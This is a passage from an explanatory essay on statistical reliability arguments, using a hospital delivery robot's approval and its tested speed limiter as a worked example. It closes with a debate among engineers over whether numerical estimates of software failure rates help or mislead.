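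Ordinary tests are not a practical way to show that the robot meets the last limit, because they would take about 460,500 deliveries without a failure, or more than 31 years of service. The robot therefore has a separate electronic speed limiter, which keeps it slow enough that contact is harmless. To test the limiter, a rig replays the motor commands of one delivery in ten seconds, with dangerous commands added, so one rig can complete all 460,500 trials in 53 days. Butler and Finelli allow for this kind of exception for simple systems that need few inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time.

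| Claim | Evidence | Upper bound | Assumption most in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late deliveries at most 2% | 4 in 1,000 random runs | 1.05% | Test days resemble ordinary days |
| Collisions at most 0.5% | 0 in the same runs | 0.39% | People behave as they did in the test |
| Harmful collisions at most 1 in 100,000 | 0 limiter failures in 460,500 rig trials | 1 in 100,000 | The limiter works as well in service as on the rig |

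The limit in the third claim would hold even if every limiter failure led to a harmful collision, so the argument doesn't multiply the limiter's failure rate by the collision rate or assume that limiter failures and collisions are independent. It still depends on the supposedly safe speed being harmless to frail patients, which the hospital supports with measurements of contact force.

The file also contains evidence against approval. In simulation the robot often slid on wet floors, so the hospital excludes them and keeps the robot docked during cleaning. Another customer reported that a limiter failed after its connector corroded. The rig trials, at only 53 days, were too short to reveal this, so the manufacturer fits a sealed connector and the hospital tests the limiter every morning.

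Hospital staff run the tests, and none of them helped choose the build. An outside engineer recalculates the bounds from the raw logs, rules on disputed runs without knowing how each ruling would affect the total, and looks for reasons to refuse approval. She estimates a 3 per cent chance that the test runs were unrepresentative and a 2 per cent chance that the rig missed an important fault. Adding the 5 per cent statistical error gives at most a 10 per cent chance that at least one of the claims is false.

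She approves the robot for six months on dry floors, about 7,300 deliveries. If harmful collisions happened at exactly the maximum allowed rate, the chance of one in that time would be about 7 per cent. The hospital accepts this risk because the alternative, having staff push heavy trolleys, also injures people.

Small changes in the evidence would have reversed the verdict. One collision in the 1,000 runs would have raised that bound to 0.58 per cent, and one limiter failure on the rig would have raised the third bound to 1.4 in 100,000. In service, the hospital will withdraw approval if the limiter fails a morning test, if a contact at the permitted speed injures anyone, or if it finds that someone left failed runs out of the log. The limiter evidence carries over to a new build if the limiter and the commands it may receive stay the same.

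### Discipline or false precision

Engineers disagree about whether such numbers help. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that some practitioners they respect consider it infeasible to measure the probability of design faults. These critics think that demanding such figures wastes resources and tempts people to deceive themselves. Aviation relies on a strict development process because the people who wrote its software guidance had no confidence in the available methods of estimating software errors. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a tension within the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. One part of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at the strictest safety level, while another states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

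The hospital's file illustrates the critics' concern. Its most precise evidence is about late deliveries, which matter least. The 2 per cent doubt about the rig is one engineer's opinion, but it is added to a calculated error probability. A manager who sees only "95 per cent confidence" could easily overlook the corroded connector.

Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it. They count it as a benefit when a probabilistic argument shows that there is little ground for confidence before release. In the hospital's case, fixing the limits in advance prevented anyone from excusing a collision afterwards. The robot has a limiter because the arithmetic showed that ordinary test runs could never support the injury claim. A purely qualitative review might also have recommended a limiter, but it would not have shown how many trials the limiter needed.

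The critics' objection is strongest for very low target failure rates, where almost all the confidence comes from judgement. One practical response is to limit how reliable any software can be assumed to be. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British nuclear guidance from 1991 that barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower rate had to achieve it through separate protection. They later stressed that they had never proposed one numerical limit for all systems, because the evidence available for a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system is very different from that available for a national air-traffic network.
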